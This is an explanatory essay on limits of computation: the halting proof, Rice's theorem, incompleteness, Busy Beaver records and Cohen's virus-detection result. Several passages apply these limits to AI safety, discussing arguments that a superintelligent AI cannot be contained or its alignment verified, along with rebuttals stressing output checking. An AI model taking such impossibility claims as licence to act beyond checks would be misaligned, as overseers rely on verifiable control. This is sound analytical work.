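# Limits on predicting what algorithms will do, and whether checking their outputs can substitute

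## What it means to predict a program and to check its output

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing laid its foundations in the 1930s. Its best-known result is that no single procedure can predict, for every program, what that program will do. People who use programs seldom rely on prediction alone, and also run a program and examine its output closely. Some writers nonetheless conclude from the result that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of an advanced AI system.

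*Prediction in advance* means stating what a program will do on an input without first running it to the end on that input. *Output checking* means testing a particular answer, proof or proposed action after a system has produced it and before anyone relies on it. A program's output can be easy to check even when the program is very hard to predict, as a simple search through the even numbers shows.

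### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite text of instructions. Its input is the data it starts from, and a run is a computer carrying out the instructions on that input. Some runs stop, or "halt", and leave an output, while others go on forever.

To prove things about all programs at once, mathematicians use a simple model that Turing invented in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding a symbol (here 0 or 1), and a head positioned over one cell. It is always in one of finitely many states. A table of rules determines its next move from the current state and the symbol under the head. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses the entry 1RB to mean "write 1, move one cell right, go to state B". Some entries may be blank, and the machine halts if it reaches one.

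An example machine has two states, A and B, and three rules. In state A, it follows 1RB when it reads 0 and 1LB when it reads 1. In state B, it follows 1LA when it reads 0 and has no rule for 1. It starts in state A on a tape of zeros. The last column below shows four cells of the tape after each step, with the head's cell in bold.

| Step | State | Symbol read | Rule | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
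| 1 | A | 0 | 1RB | 0 0 1 **0** |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1LA | 0 0 **1** 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1LB | 0 **0** 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1LA | **0** 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1RB | 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | none | halts |

Six steps is the longest that any halting machine of this size can run from a tape of zeros. Suppose the first rule is changed from 1RB to 0RA. The machine then writes 0, moves right, stays in state A and reads another 0, which is the same situation it was in before the step. We can therefore predict from the rules, without running the machine, that it will move right forever.

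*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes the Church–Turing thesis as the assumption that a Turing machine can compute every computable function. If this is true, any limit on what Turing machines can compute also applies to all software, even though real programs look nothing like Turing machines.

A *universal* Turing machine takes as input a description of another machine, followed by that machine's own input, and produces whatever the other machine would have produced. A laptop that runs whatever its owner downloads is an everyday example. The textbook construction by George Boolos and his co-authors, which *How to Verify a Turing Machine with Dafny* (2026) retraces, encodes the machine to be imitated as a single whole number. Universality lets programs serve as data for other programs, so we can sensibly ask for a program that predicts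 programs. Imitation alone is a poor way to predict, because a universal machine that imitates the drifting machine above will also run forever, without ever indicating that it won't stop.

### A search that may never end

In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This is now one of the oldest open problems in mathematics. A short program can search for a counterexample. It goes through the even numbers in order, starting at 4, and tries different ways of splitting each one into two parts until it finds a split where both parts are prime. Then it moves to the next even number. If no split works, it prints the number and halts.

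For most even numbers above 2, a search quickly finds two primes that add up to the number. The search takes a little longer for 98, because subtracting 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17 leaves a composite number, and the first split that works is 19 + 79. Every even number above 2 that anyone has tried so far is the sum of two primes. *Checking the Goldbach conjecture* (Buzzard, 2022) cites a 1993 computation that reached 4 × 10¹¹, and the encyclopedia article *Binary goldbach conjecture* puts the limit of later searches at 4 × 10¹⁸.

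A program a few lines long can check each even number from 4 upward and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so predicting whether it halts is equivalent to settling the conjecture. Nobody has done that in more than 280 years, although the program contains nothing hidden or random.

The Goldbach program is small even as a Turing machine. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (Tristan Stérin and Damien Woods, 2021) mentions a Goldbach machine with 4,888 states. By then, an anonymous programmer had posted a far smaller design, which writes an even number as a row of 1s and uses a 0 to divide the row into two candidate primes. *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture* (Leng, 2024) proves that the design works. The proof uses Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing formal proofs) in which a small trusted core,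 the kernel, checks every step. Leng then noticed that two of the 27 states were identical and that one case could never arise, which reduced the count to 25. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* prints the whole table of rules on a few lines, next to a 21-state version that Google DeepMind released in October 2026, which the wiki marks as not independently verified.

The Lean proof mattered because "verified" had meant something looser before. According to participants in the same discussion, the check on an earlier 43-state machine consisted of talking to its designers about how it was supposed to work and then watching it in a simulator. Leng's proof covers the entire run, however long. It establishes that the machine halts if and only if the conjecture is false, which is a firm prediction about the machine's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the machine will halt.

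Such cases also arise when nobody has deliberately built a famous problem into a machine. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes an AI system that studied six-state machines for which nobody had been able to determine whether they halt. The system found and formally proved that, for eleven of them, halting is equivalent to a question about repeatedly applying a simple arithmetic rule. These eleven had no earlier documented analysis, and nobody had designed them to do arithmetic.

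### What one finished run can settle

Suppose the Goldbach program halts and prints an even number N. Checking this answer would take no new mathematics. For every prime p up to half of N, the checker computes N − p and confirms that it is not prime. This would take a lot of computation, since N would have to exceed 4 × 10¹⁸ and about 5 × 10¹⁶ primes lie below half of that. But the computation is finite and routine, and the checker can ignore all the even numbers that the program tested before N.

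The opposite answer takes far less work to check. To confirm that 98 *is* a sum of two primes, a checker needs only the pair 19 and 79. Such a pair is a *certificate*, meaning extra data that lets a checker confirm an answer with little work. Many answers have no known short certificate, so the work of checking an output can range from trivial to enormous.

"This program halts" is an *existence claim*, a claim of the form "at some point this happens", and one finished computation can confirm it. "This program never halts" is a *never claim*, which has the form "this never happens". One finished computation can refute a never claim, but none can confirm it. (Logicians write Σ₁ for existence claims and Π₁ for never claims.) Goldbach's conjecture is a never claim because it amounts to the statement that no exception ever turns up. The searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ may raise a mathematician's confidence,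 but they leave infinitely many even numbers unchecked, as would any longer finite search.

People often want to know that software will never do something, such as crash, leak a password or send a forbidden command. A successful run is evidence for such a claim but doesn't prove it, because a different run could still fail.

Other claims have neither form. *An Intuitionistic Glance at Primes* (2025) gives the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Finding a new pair does not confirm the conjecture, because that pair might be the last, and no finite search can refute it. Similarly, no finite run can confirm or refute the claim that a program eventually answers every request.

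A proof can confirm that a program will never do something. If someone proved Goldbach's conjecture, other people could check the proof line by line and would then know that the program runs forever. Prediction and checking are therefore less separate than they first appear, since checking the mathematician's output would yield a prediction about the program.

### Deciding and proving

A type of question is *decidable* if some program always stops with the right yes-or-no answer. "Is this even number the sum of two primes?" is decidable, because for any number there are only finitely many pairs to try. The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops on that input. Turing proved that no program can do this.

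Decidability is a property of whole families of questions, and much confusion comes from applying the term to a single question. As *An Intuitionistic Glance at Primes* points out, a fixed conjecture has one truth value. Take a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts if it finds one. Either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts. That single question is therefore trivially decidable, but this is useless because nobody knows which of the two answers is correct. Likewise, the undecidability of the halting problem does not make any particular program unpredictable. Alfonseca and colleagues note in their glossary that the result rules out predicting all programs but leaves open predicting many of them.

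Halting is a *behavioural property*, meaning a property of what a program does rather than how its code is written. Another is whether a program accepts exactly one password. The number of states in a program's table is not a behavioural property, because machines with different numbers of states can behave the same way. Leng's 27-state and 25-state machines, for example, halt under exactly the same condition.

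A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules precise enough that a program can check whether a text is a valid proof. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. Another is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is stronger and suffices for almost all ordinary mathematics. A formal system is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Consistency is itself a never claim. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a Turing machine that works through all the proofs in ZF, one after another, and halts if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1.

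A formal system is *sound* if it proves only truths, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it. Then adding the axiom "the Goldbach program halts" to PA would produce a system that is consistent but proves a falsehood. Similarly, a checker is sound if it accepts no false claim or, when it relies on random choices, accepts one only with small probability. A checker of Goldbach counterexamples that tried no prime above 17 would be unsound, since it would accept 98 as a counterexample even though 98 = 19 + 79.

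### Ignorance and impossibility

In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Turing wrote, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." Alfonseca and colleagues open their argument that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine with this remark. But Turing attributed his surprise largely to not having done enough calculation to decide what to expect. More work can remedy that kind of ignorance, whereas impossibility, in the sense of the halting theorems, means that no method will handle every case, however hard anyone works.

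A very hard problem can seem impossible, and experts have mistaken one for the other. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the most steps a Turing machine with a given number of states can take before halting, starting from a tape of zeros. A year later he judged that for four states the situation "seems to be entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published the answer, 107 steps, in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the suspected answer for five states, 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard and colleagues proved it with a proof assistant by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. In a playful reference to this history, they predicted that nobody will ever prove the value for six states.

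Their pessimism has some basis. *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*, in Quanta Magazine, reports that a six-state machine called Antihydra almost certainly never halts, but that proving this seems to require new ideas in pure mathematics. But such problems are sometimes solved. According to BusyBeaverWiki, James Randels outlined a machine in 1965 that would halt only if it found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody knew whether it would halt until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem almost thirty years later, which showed that it never does.

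Nobody knows which of the two holds for the Goldbach program. If the conjecture is false, a long enough run will find a counterexample, and the present uncertainty is just ignorance. If it is true, a proof may exist in ZF or in some stronger system, or the systems that mathematicians now trust may contain no proof.

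## Why no program can predict every other program

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable takes any proposed predictor and uses it to build a program that the predictor gets wrong.

### The halting proof

Suppose someone has written a perfect predictor, H. It takes two texts, a program P and an input x, and always stops with a correct answer: "halts" if P would eventually stop on x, and "runs forever" if it would not. H may use any method, including running P for a while before answering, so the proof covers more than prediction in advance.

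A program is a text and can therefore be its own input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. Using H, a programmer writes a program D, whose input is the text of some program P. D has three steps:

1. Run H on program P with input P.
2. If H outputs "halts", loop forever.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", stop.

D is an ordinary program, since H is one by assumption and the rest of D takes only a few lines. When D runs on its own text, step 1 runs H on program D with input D, so H must predict the run already in progress. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, but we assumed it was right about every program, so H cannot exist.

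Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*. The argument uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, in which each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. The diagonal cells record whether each program halts on its own text. Given any program's text, D does the opposite of what that program's diagonal cell records, so neither "halts" nor "does not halt" can be correct in D's own diagonal cell.

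For example, someone could write an H that runs P for a million steps, then outputs "halts" if P has stopped and "runs forever" if it hasn't. The D built from this H spends more than a million steps on step 1 alone. D is still running when H reaches its limit, so H outputs "runs forever", and then D stops. Raising the limit to a billion doesn't help, because the D built from the new H is slower too. If H has no limit and runs P until it stops, D never gets past step 1. In this case D does run forever, but H never outputs that answer.

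Textbooks usually credit the proof to Turing's 1936 paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many of these attributions and examines whether they are accurate, since Turing asked which digit-printing machines go on printing forever.

### Faster computers, other languages and random choices

A faster computer would run both H and D in less time, but the contradiction concerns whether D ever stops, so speed doesn't affect it. Changing the programming language doesn't help either, because any program in one general-purpose language can be translated into any other. A perfect predictor in one such language would therefore give us a perfect predictor in all of them.

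Letting H make random choices does not help, even though D cannot do the opposite of an answer that varies from run to run. Suppose H flips coins and answers each question correctly with probability at least 2/3. A program without coins could then work through all the possible sequences of flips, adding up separately the probabilities of those that lead to "halts" and those that lead to "runs forever". The total for the right answer must eventually exceed 1/2, while the total for the wrong one can never exceed 1/3. The program could therefore always identify the right answer without randomness, and we already know that no program can do that.

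Bienvenu states a more general theorem in *Probabilistic algorithms in computability theory*, which goes back to Karel de Leeuw and others in the 1950s. If a machine with a random source outputs a particular infinite sequence with probability above zero, then a machine without randomness can compute that sequence. No such machine can compute the full list of correct halting answers, so the probability that a coin-flipping machine produces the list is zero. The physicist Seth Lloyd points out in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) that quantum computers face the same limit. An ordinary computer can simulate them, although it may take far longer.

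### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the limit on predicting halting also applies to every other behavioural property of programs, except trivial ones, which either all programs have or none do.

Trevisan and Williams (2012), in *Notes on Rice's Theorem*, state the theorem precisely in modern terms. A machine *accepts* an input if it stops and answers yes, and its *language* is the set of all inputs it accepts. For any set of languages C, either no machine's language belongs to C, or every machine's does, or the question of whether a given machine's language belongs to C is undecidable. The first two cases are trivial, because a program that always prints "no" is right in the first and one that always prints "yes" is right in the second. For the property "accepts exactly one password", C is the set of all languages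 with one member. Some machines have such a language and others don't, so no program can test for this property correctly for every machine.

The proof is a *reduction*, which shows that a perfect test for one question would give us a perfect test for another that we already know is undecidable. This version follows Trevisan and Williams but uses halting where they use acceptance.

Suppose that a program R perfectly tests for some non-trivial property. Suppose also that a machine that accepts nothing lacks the property. Since the property is non-trivial, some machine G has it. To find out whether a program T halts on an input w, write a new machine N that does the following on any input x:

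1. Set x aside and run T on w.
2. If T stops, run G on x and give G's answer.

If T halts on w, N accepts exactly the inputs that G accepts, so N has the property. If T runs forever on w, N never reaches step 2, so it accepts nothing and lacks the property. R's answer about N would therefore settle whether T halts on w, without anyone running N, because R takes only N's text as input. But no program can settle halting for every T and w, so R cannot exist. If a machine that accepts nothing *has* the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, since swapping the answers of a perfect test for one gives a perfect test for the other.

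In the password example, let G accept only the word "swordfish". Then N accepts one password if T halts and none if it doesn't.

Rice showed that the limit remains even if the test only has to be right about functions that always give an output. For any program T, we can write a second program that, on input n, runs T for n steps and outputs 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The second program stops on every input, yet it outputs 1 for some n exactly when T halts. Rice concluded that no general method extracts any information at all about the set that a program produces, but added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

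### A program that may delete a file

Suppose that a file-managing program may delete files in one folder and nowhere else. Before installing it, the owner of the computer wants to know whether it will ever delete a file outside that folder. Take an arbitrary program T and write a file manager that does two things:

1. Run T in a simulator that has no access to any files.
2. Delete a file outside the permitted folder.

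The forbidden deletion happens if and only if T halts. A perfect test for whether a program ever deletes outside the folder would therefore decide, for every T, whether T halts, so no such test exists. T runs inside a simulator because it might otherwise delete a forbidden file itself and then run forever, and the deletion would no longer show whether T halts. If T is the Goldbach program, the owner would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to learn whether the file is at risk.

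Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction in their argument about superintelligent machines, replacing the deletion with an act that harms humans. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, condenses the construction into two lines of code and objects that engineers work with particular programs, not arbitrary ones.

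The file manager case needs a separate proof because Rice's theorem, as stated above, concerns only which inputs a machine accepts, and a deletion happens during the run. Some questions about what happens during a run are decidable. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give the example of whether a machine ever uses more than 500 cells of its tape on a given input. A tester can run the machine until it reaches a 501st cell, stops, or repeats an earlier configuration. One of these must happen because a machine limited to 500 cells has only finitely many configurations.

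The owner can also block the forbidden deletion when the program requests it, which requires no prediction.

### Four demands that no predictor can meet together

The perfect test for forbidden deletions would have to meet four demands:

- It covers all programs.
- It always answers.
- It is always right.
- It judges what a program does and not how its code is written.

The theorems rule out only a test that meets all the demands at once. A test can meet any three of them, as three small file managers illustrate. *Direct* deletes a forbidden file and stops. *Blocked* contains the same command under the condition "if 1 = 2", so it stops without deleting anything. *Goldbach* first runs the Goldbach program, then deletes the file if that program halts.

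| Demand dropped | Test | Direct | Blocked | Goldbach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all programs | Admit only programs without loops, and work out where each condition leads | deletes | never deletes | not admitted |
| Always answers | Apply a few reliable rules, and otherwise output "don't know" | deletes | never deletes | don't know |
| Always right | Output "deletes" whenever the text contains a forbidden delete command | deletes | deletes (wrong) | deletes (wrong if Goldbach's conjecture is true) |
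| Judges behaviour | Report whether the text contains a forbidden delete command | yes | yes | yes |

Banning loops lets programmers know beforehand which programs will get an answer, so they can write theirs accordingly. But the ban is harsh, since a file manager without loops cannot go through a folder of unknown size. Milder restrictions, such as limits on memory or time, allow many more programs.

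The test that may output "don't know" can be run on any program and never gives a wrong answer. Programmers can also improve it by adding rules. If someone proved Goldbach's conjecture, for example, a programmer could add a rule for the *Goldbach* file manager. But the test would always output "don't know" for some programs, because a finite set of reliable rules that covered every program would be a perfect predictor, which is impossible.

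The third test gives a verdict on every program. As long as programs name the files they delete in plain text, it raises false alarms but misses no forbidden deletions. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many harmless programs the owner has to reject.

The last test scans the text in the same way as the third, but it never errs because its question is about the text. Its answer can therefore change even when the program's behavior doesn't. If we remove the useless line from *Blocked*, the program does what it did before, but the test's answer changes from yes to no. East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem* defines two programs as *equivalent* if they halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs. The theorem covers only properties that equivalent programs always share, so it does not rule out the last test. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial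 General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to the safety of AI systems and likewise exempts properties of the code.

### Computer viruses

In computer security, undecidability first came up in the question of who can gain access to what. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled systems in which users can pass on rights, such as the right to read a file. They showed that no program can decide in general whether a given user could ever acquire a given right, although a program can decide this for some restricted systems.

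Eight years later, Fred Cohen applied the diagonal argument to viruses. By his definition, a virus is able to infect other programs, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of the virus. The copy may differ from the original. Suppose a procedure D can always tell from a program's code whether it is a virus. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes a program named "contradictory-virus" that runs D on its own code. D must misclassify this program. If D classifies it as a virus, it infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies it as harmless, it infects another program, so it is a virus.

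The threat was practical as well as theoretical. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes the first experimental virus, which Cohen wrote in eight hours in November 1983 for a shared Unix computer. He carried out five attacks with the administrators' permission. Each gave him all rights on the system in less than an hour, and the quickest took under five minutes. The administrators then banned further experiments.

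The contradictory virus is of little use to an attacker. If the detector flags it, the mistake only stops people from running a program that would have infected nothing. The proof rules out a detector with no false positives or false negatives, but not one whose errors are mostly harmless.

Cohen still thought partial defences against viruses were possible, and he expected viruses and defences to coexist in a shifting balance. His sample virus begins with the line 1234567, and he gave a short program that refuses to run any file with that first line. An attacker who knows about the check can change the line to 123456, and the defender can then update the check. He suggested accepting a detector that flags some harmless programs and misses some viruses, provided it catches many others. He also considered limiting what programs can do. A system that can only display files cannot spread an infection,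 which might suit a simple mail system but would be useless to programmers.

Antivirus software came to search files for patterns from known viruses, and virus writers responded with viruses that rewrite themselves as they spread. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists the existence of undetectable viruses, alongside Cohen's theorem, as one of the field's two main impossibility results. A detector can always recognise a single fixed version of a virus by comparing files with it, but a self-rewriting virus can have infinitely many versions. For some such viruses, no program can recognise every version without also flagging harmless files.

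Researchers have also responded by redefining the problem. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replace virus detection with a weaker notion, "risk assessment of security hazards", which is decidable for a large class of program behaviours. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, accepts that perfect detection is impossible for general-purpose computers, and advises security researchers to redefine their problems and look for solutions that work well in practice.

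### Predictions announced to the person they concern

The diagonal argument also has an everyday form. Suppose Anna's brother announces each morning whether she will drink tea or coffee, and she always drinks the other one, so his prediction is always wrong.

Philosophers have used such cases to separate determinism from predictability. According to Takács, Karl Popper used Gödel's work in 1950 to argue that no predictor can fully predict itself, and Michael Scriven and Donald MacKay developed related arguments about free will in the 1960s. Rummens and Cuypers say a universe has *embedded predictability* if some being or computer inside it can predict all of the universe's future events. If someone wires a contrary device to such a computer's output, the computer cannot correctly predict what the device will do, even if everything in the universe follows fixed laws.

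Anna's case applies more broadly than the halting theorem in one respect. The contrary agent could be a lamp that switches on when it receives the prediction "off" and stays off when it receives "on". The halting theorem does not limit anyone's ability to predict this lamp, because the lamp has no loops or memory and responds at once. Yet any predictor that sends the lamp its prediction will be wrong, even an oracle that no computer could imitate.

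But anyone who knows the lamp's wiring can predict exactly what it will do after each announcement. Anna's brother could also write "coffee" in a sealed envelope, announce "tea" and be right every day. Takács concludes that no omniscient predictor can exist, even as an abstract idea, but Anna's stubbornness doesn't support this, because a predictor who keeps the prediction secret can still be right about her.

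An announced prediction can come true even when people react against it, if their reaction changes gradually with the prediction. Suppose a swimming pool publishes a forecast of n visitors, and 90 − n/2 people then come because some people avoid crowds. If the pool forecasts 80 visitors, only 50 come, but a forecast of 60 would be correct.

Keeping the halting predictor H's prediction secret would not stop D from contradicting it, because D contains a copy of H and computes the prediction itself. A sealed envelope stops Anna from deliberately contradicting her brother's prediction only because she cannot work out what it says. If he followed a published procedure, and she had the time and information to carry it out before breakfast, she could contradict his prediction too.

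Lloyd applies the halting proof to decision-makers who try to foresee their own decisions. He models each one as a program that answers yes or no to a question, or never answers. No general method can predict what every such program will decide. A program that can simulate any other, including itself, must sometimes fail to answer questions about its own future decisions. A time limit makes the decisions predictable in principle, but any general method must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker does. Lloyd thinks people feel free because they don't know what they will decide until they have thought it through.

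Lloyd concludes more from the theorem than it supports. He proposes a short questionnaire for free will, in which anyone who can simulate their own behaviour and also claims to predict their own decisions must be lying. But a limit on general methods does not stop a person from correctly predicting most, or even all, of the choices they actually face. Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the person deciding, though his own example suggests otherwise. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He studied the menu at length and felt that anything was possible, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would.

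## Gödel's theorems and programs whose behaviour cannot be proved

Even without a general method, mathematicians can often predict what a particular program will do by finding a proof. But Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out axioms that could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. Gödel proved the theorem in 1931, five years before Turing's paper, but a shorter proof starts from the halting problem.

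### From the halting problem to the first theorem

Suppose F is a sound formal system that proves every true claim of the form "program P never halts on input x". To find out whether a particular P halts on x, we could alternate between two tasks, doing one step of each in turn:

1. Run P on x.
2. Go through all possible texts, shortest first, and check whether any of them is a proof in F that P never halts on x.

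If P halts, the first task ends. If P runs forever, F has a proof of this, and the search eventually reaches it. Because F is sound, it has no such proof for a program that halts. We would therefore always get the right answer, which contradicts the halting theorem. So for every sound formal system, some program runs forever on some input but the system cannot prove it. *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* gives a closely related argument, which involves searching for a proof either way without running P.

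The argument relies on F being able to express claims about programs, which even fairly weak systems can do. According to *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem*, for every Turing machine and input there is a formula about whole numbers that is true exactly if the machine accepts the input. Using only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical symbols, the formula expresses that some number encodes an accepting configuration. The theorem therefore applies to PA as well as to ZF.

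F cannot prove that P *halts* either, since P never halts and F is sound. Logicians call a claim *independent* of a system if the system can neither prove nor refute it. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, also gives the older name, "undecidable". In this sense, the word describes a single statement relative to one system, not a family of questions.

Soundness is a stronger assumption than the theorem needs. *The Undecidability of BB(748)* (Riebel, 2023) recounts that Gödel assumed a condition slightly stronger than consistency, and that J. Barkley Rosser showed five years later that consistency is enough. If F is consistent, it never proves a false never claim. When a program halts, F can prove that it does, because the finished run can be written out step by step as a proof. If F also proved that the program never halts, F would be inconsistent. A consistent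 F could still prove that a program halts when it doesn't, but Rosser found a claim that F can neither prove nor refute as long as it is consistent.

### Why a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency

The argument so far shows that there are unprovable claims that a program never halts, without giving an example. We can construct one with a diagonal argument. Let M be a program that takes the text of a program P, searches F's proofs for one showing that P never halts when run on its own text, and halts if it finds one. We then run M on its own text.

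If F had a proof that M never halts on its own text, M would find the proof and halt. F would then also prove that M halts, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, M runs forever on its own text and F cannot prove that it does. Gödel's original example was a sentence about its own provability. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) explains this example in terms of the halting problem.

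The second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside F. Systems such as PA and ZF are strong enough to prove the statement "if F is consistent, then M never halts on its own text". If F could also prove "F is consistent", it could prove that M never halts on its own text. But we have just seen that a consistent F cannot prove this. So no sufficiently strong consistent system can prove its own consistency. Most of the work in a full proof is showing that F can reproduce the argument, including the step from "this run halts" to "F proves that this run halts".

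An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent would show that ZF is inconsistent. Reasons to trust a system therefore have to come from outside it, for example from a stronger system that people already trust.

### A program that looks for a contradiction in ZF

The second theorem applies to the earlier program that searches ZF's proofs and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because this would amount to proving that ZF is consistent.

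Many authors instead use ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice. This makes no difference here, because a contradiction in ZFC could be turned into one in ZF.

Almost every mathematician would confidently predict that the program runs forever, since nobody has found a contradiction in ZF in about a century of use. Running the program adds little to this confidence. In 2016, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the first explicit Turing machine of roughly this kind, built by his student Adam Yedidia, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. They ran it for about a day and it didn't halt, but a machine built with the same tools to test whether every perfect square is less than 5 took more than an hour to reach 9 and halt.

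### How small such machines have become

The general argument does not show how complicated a program must be before ZF fails to settle its behaviour. If it took millions of instructions, the limit might never matter. Yedidia's machine has 7,910 states (the first announcement gave 7,918), and Aaronson estimated that a machine searching directly for contradictions in ZFC would have needed millions of states.

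Yedidia reduced the number of states most by using an interpreter. Translating every instruction of a program into its own group of states makes a machine grow very quickly. His machine instead writes a compact program on its tape and then interprets it, and the interpreter needs about 4,000 states however long the program is. He also packed more of the program into each state. A state in a large machine has to specify which state comes next, and this choice can carry information.

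The machine tests a statement about graphs, devised by the logician Harvey Friedman, rather than searching directly for contradictions. The statement is much easier to program than set theory, but concluding that the machine runs forever requires assuming that a theory stronger than ZFC is consistent. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the machine also depends on a result for which Friedman has published no proof. Stefan O'Rear soon went back to a direct search, which removes the need for the stronger theory, as Aaronson explains in *Three announcements*. O'Rear's machine was also far smaller.

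BusyBeaverWiki keeps a history of the records. The main steps are below.

| States | Date | Found by | Proof in Rocq | AI systems used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | no | none listed |
| 748 | 2016 or 2017 | O'Rear | no | none listed |
| 745 | 2023 | Riebel | no | none listed |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | no | none listed |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | no | none listed |
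| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | no | none listed |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | yes | ChatGPT for the machine, Claude for the proof |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | yes | ChatGPT for the machine, GPT and Claude for the proof |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | yes | Claude for the proof |

The 215-state machine was still the record in early November 2026. None of these entries describes how the person and the AI system divided the work.

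The proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, matter because such machines are easy to get wrong. Nobody can tell from reading a table of several hundred states that the machine searches for contradictions in set theory, and a small bug could make it run forever for a trivial reason. Only the last three machines have a linked formal proof, so the machine-checked bounds start at 254 rather than 335 or 432.

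If ZF cannot settle a machine's behaviour, neither can PA, which is weaker. The 215-state machine therefore now also beats the 372-state record that Matthew House set in February 2026 with a machine built specifically for PA. House also built a 493-state machine whose behaviour cannot be settled in a theory considerably stronger than ZFC, so a machine that is undecidable in a stronger theory doesn't necessarily have to be much larger.

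The rule table of the 215-state machine has 430 entries, and each entry picks one of about 860 possible moves. The whole table takes roughly 4,200 bits, or about half a kilobyte. So if ZF is consistent, even a program this short can have behaviour that cannot be predicted by a proof in ZF.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

The answer to Radó's question for machines with n states is the *Busy Beaver number* S(n), the length of the longest halting run from a tape of zeros. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

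If we knew S(n), we could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a tape of zeros by running it for S(n) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never halt. A program that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for this starting tape, which is also impossible. An upper bound on S(n) would work too, so no computable function can stay above S(n) for all n, and the Busy Beaver numbers eventually outgrow every computable sequence.

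Each S(n) is nonetheless a definite whole number, and any particular value may be provable, but ZF can prove only finitely many of them. Suppose ZF proved that S(215) equals some specific number k. ZF could also prove, by writing out the run, that the 215-state machine is still running after k steps. It would follow that the machine never halts, so ZF would have proved its own consistency. The same argument applies to every n above 215, since we can add states that the machine never uses.

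According to BusyBeaverWiki, Oscar Cunningham noticed that if the true value of S(215) were added as an axiom to PA, a weaker system than ZF, the resulting system could prove that ZF is consistent. ZF itself cannot prove this.

### Settling every five-state machine

By contrast, the proof that S(5) = 47,176,870 shows how much patient work can prove about particular programs. Each of the ten entries in a five-state table can be filled in 21 ways, including leaving it blank, which gives about 16.7 trillion tables. Blanchard and colleagues reduced these to 181,385,789 by filling in an entry only when a run reaches it. For example, if the first rule makes the machine move right forever in state A, the other nine entries are never used, so about 794 billion tables can be dealt with at once.

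A program called a *decider* then examines each remaining machine and outputs "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025) note in *Turing machines deciders, part I* that, by the halting theorem, no decider can always avoid "unknown". But when one decider outputs "unknown", the machine can go to another that looks for a different pattern.

The simplest decider in that paper runs a machine for a limited time and records every configuration, meaning the state, the position of the head and the contents of the tape. If a configuration occurs twice, the machine must repeat itself forever. For example, a machine that follows 0RB when it reads 0 in state A and 0LA when it reads 0 in state B returns to its starting configuration after two steps, so the decider outputs "never halts". It outputs "unknown" for the machine that drifts right forever, because the head is always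 in a new position. A second decider identifies that machine as never halting by detecting a pattern that repeats further along the tape.

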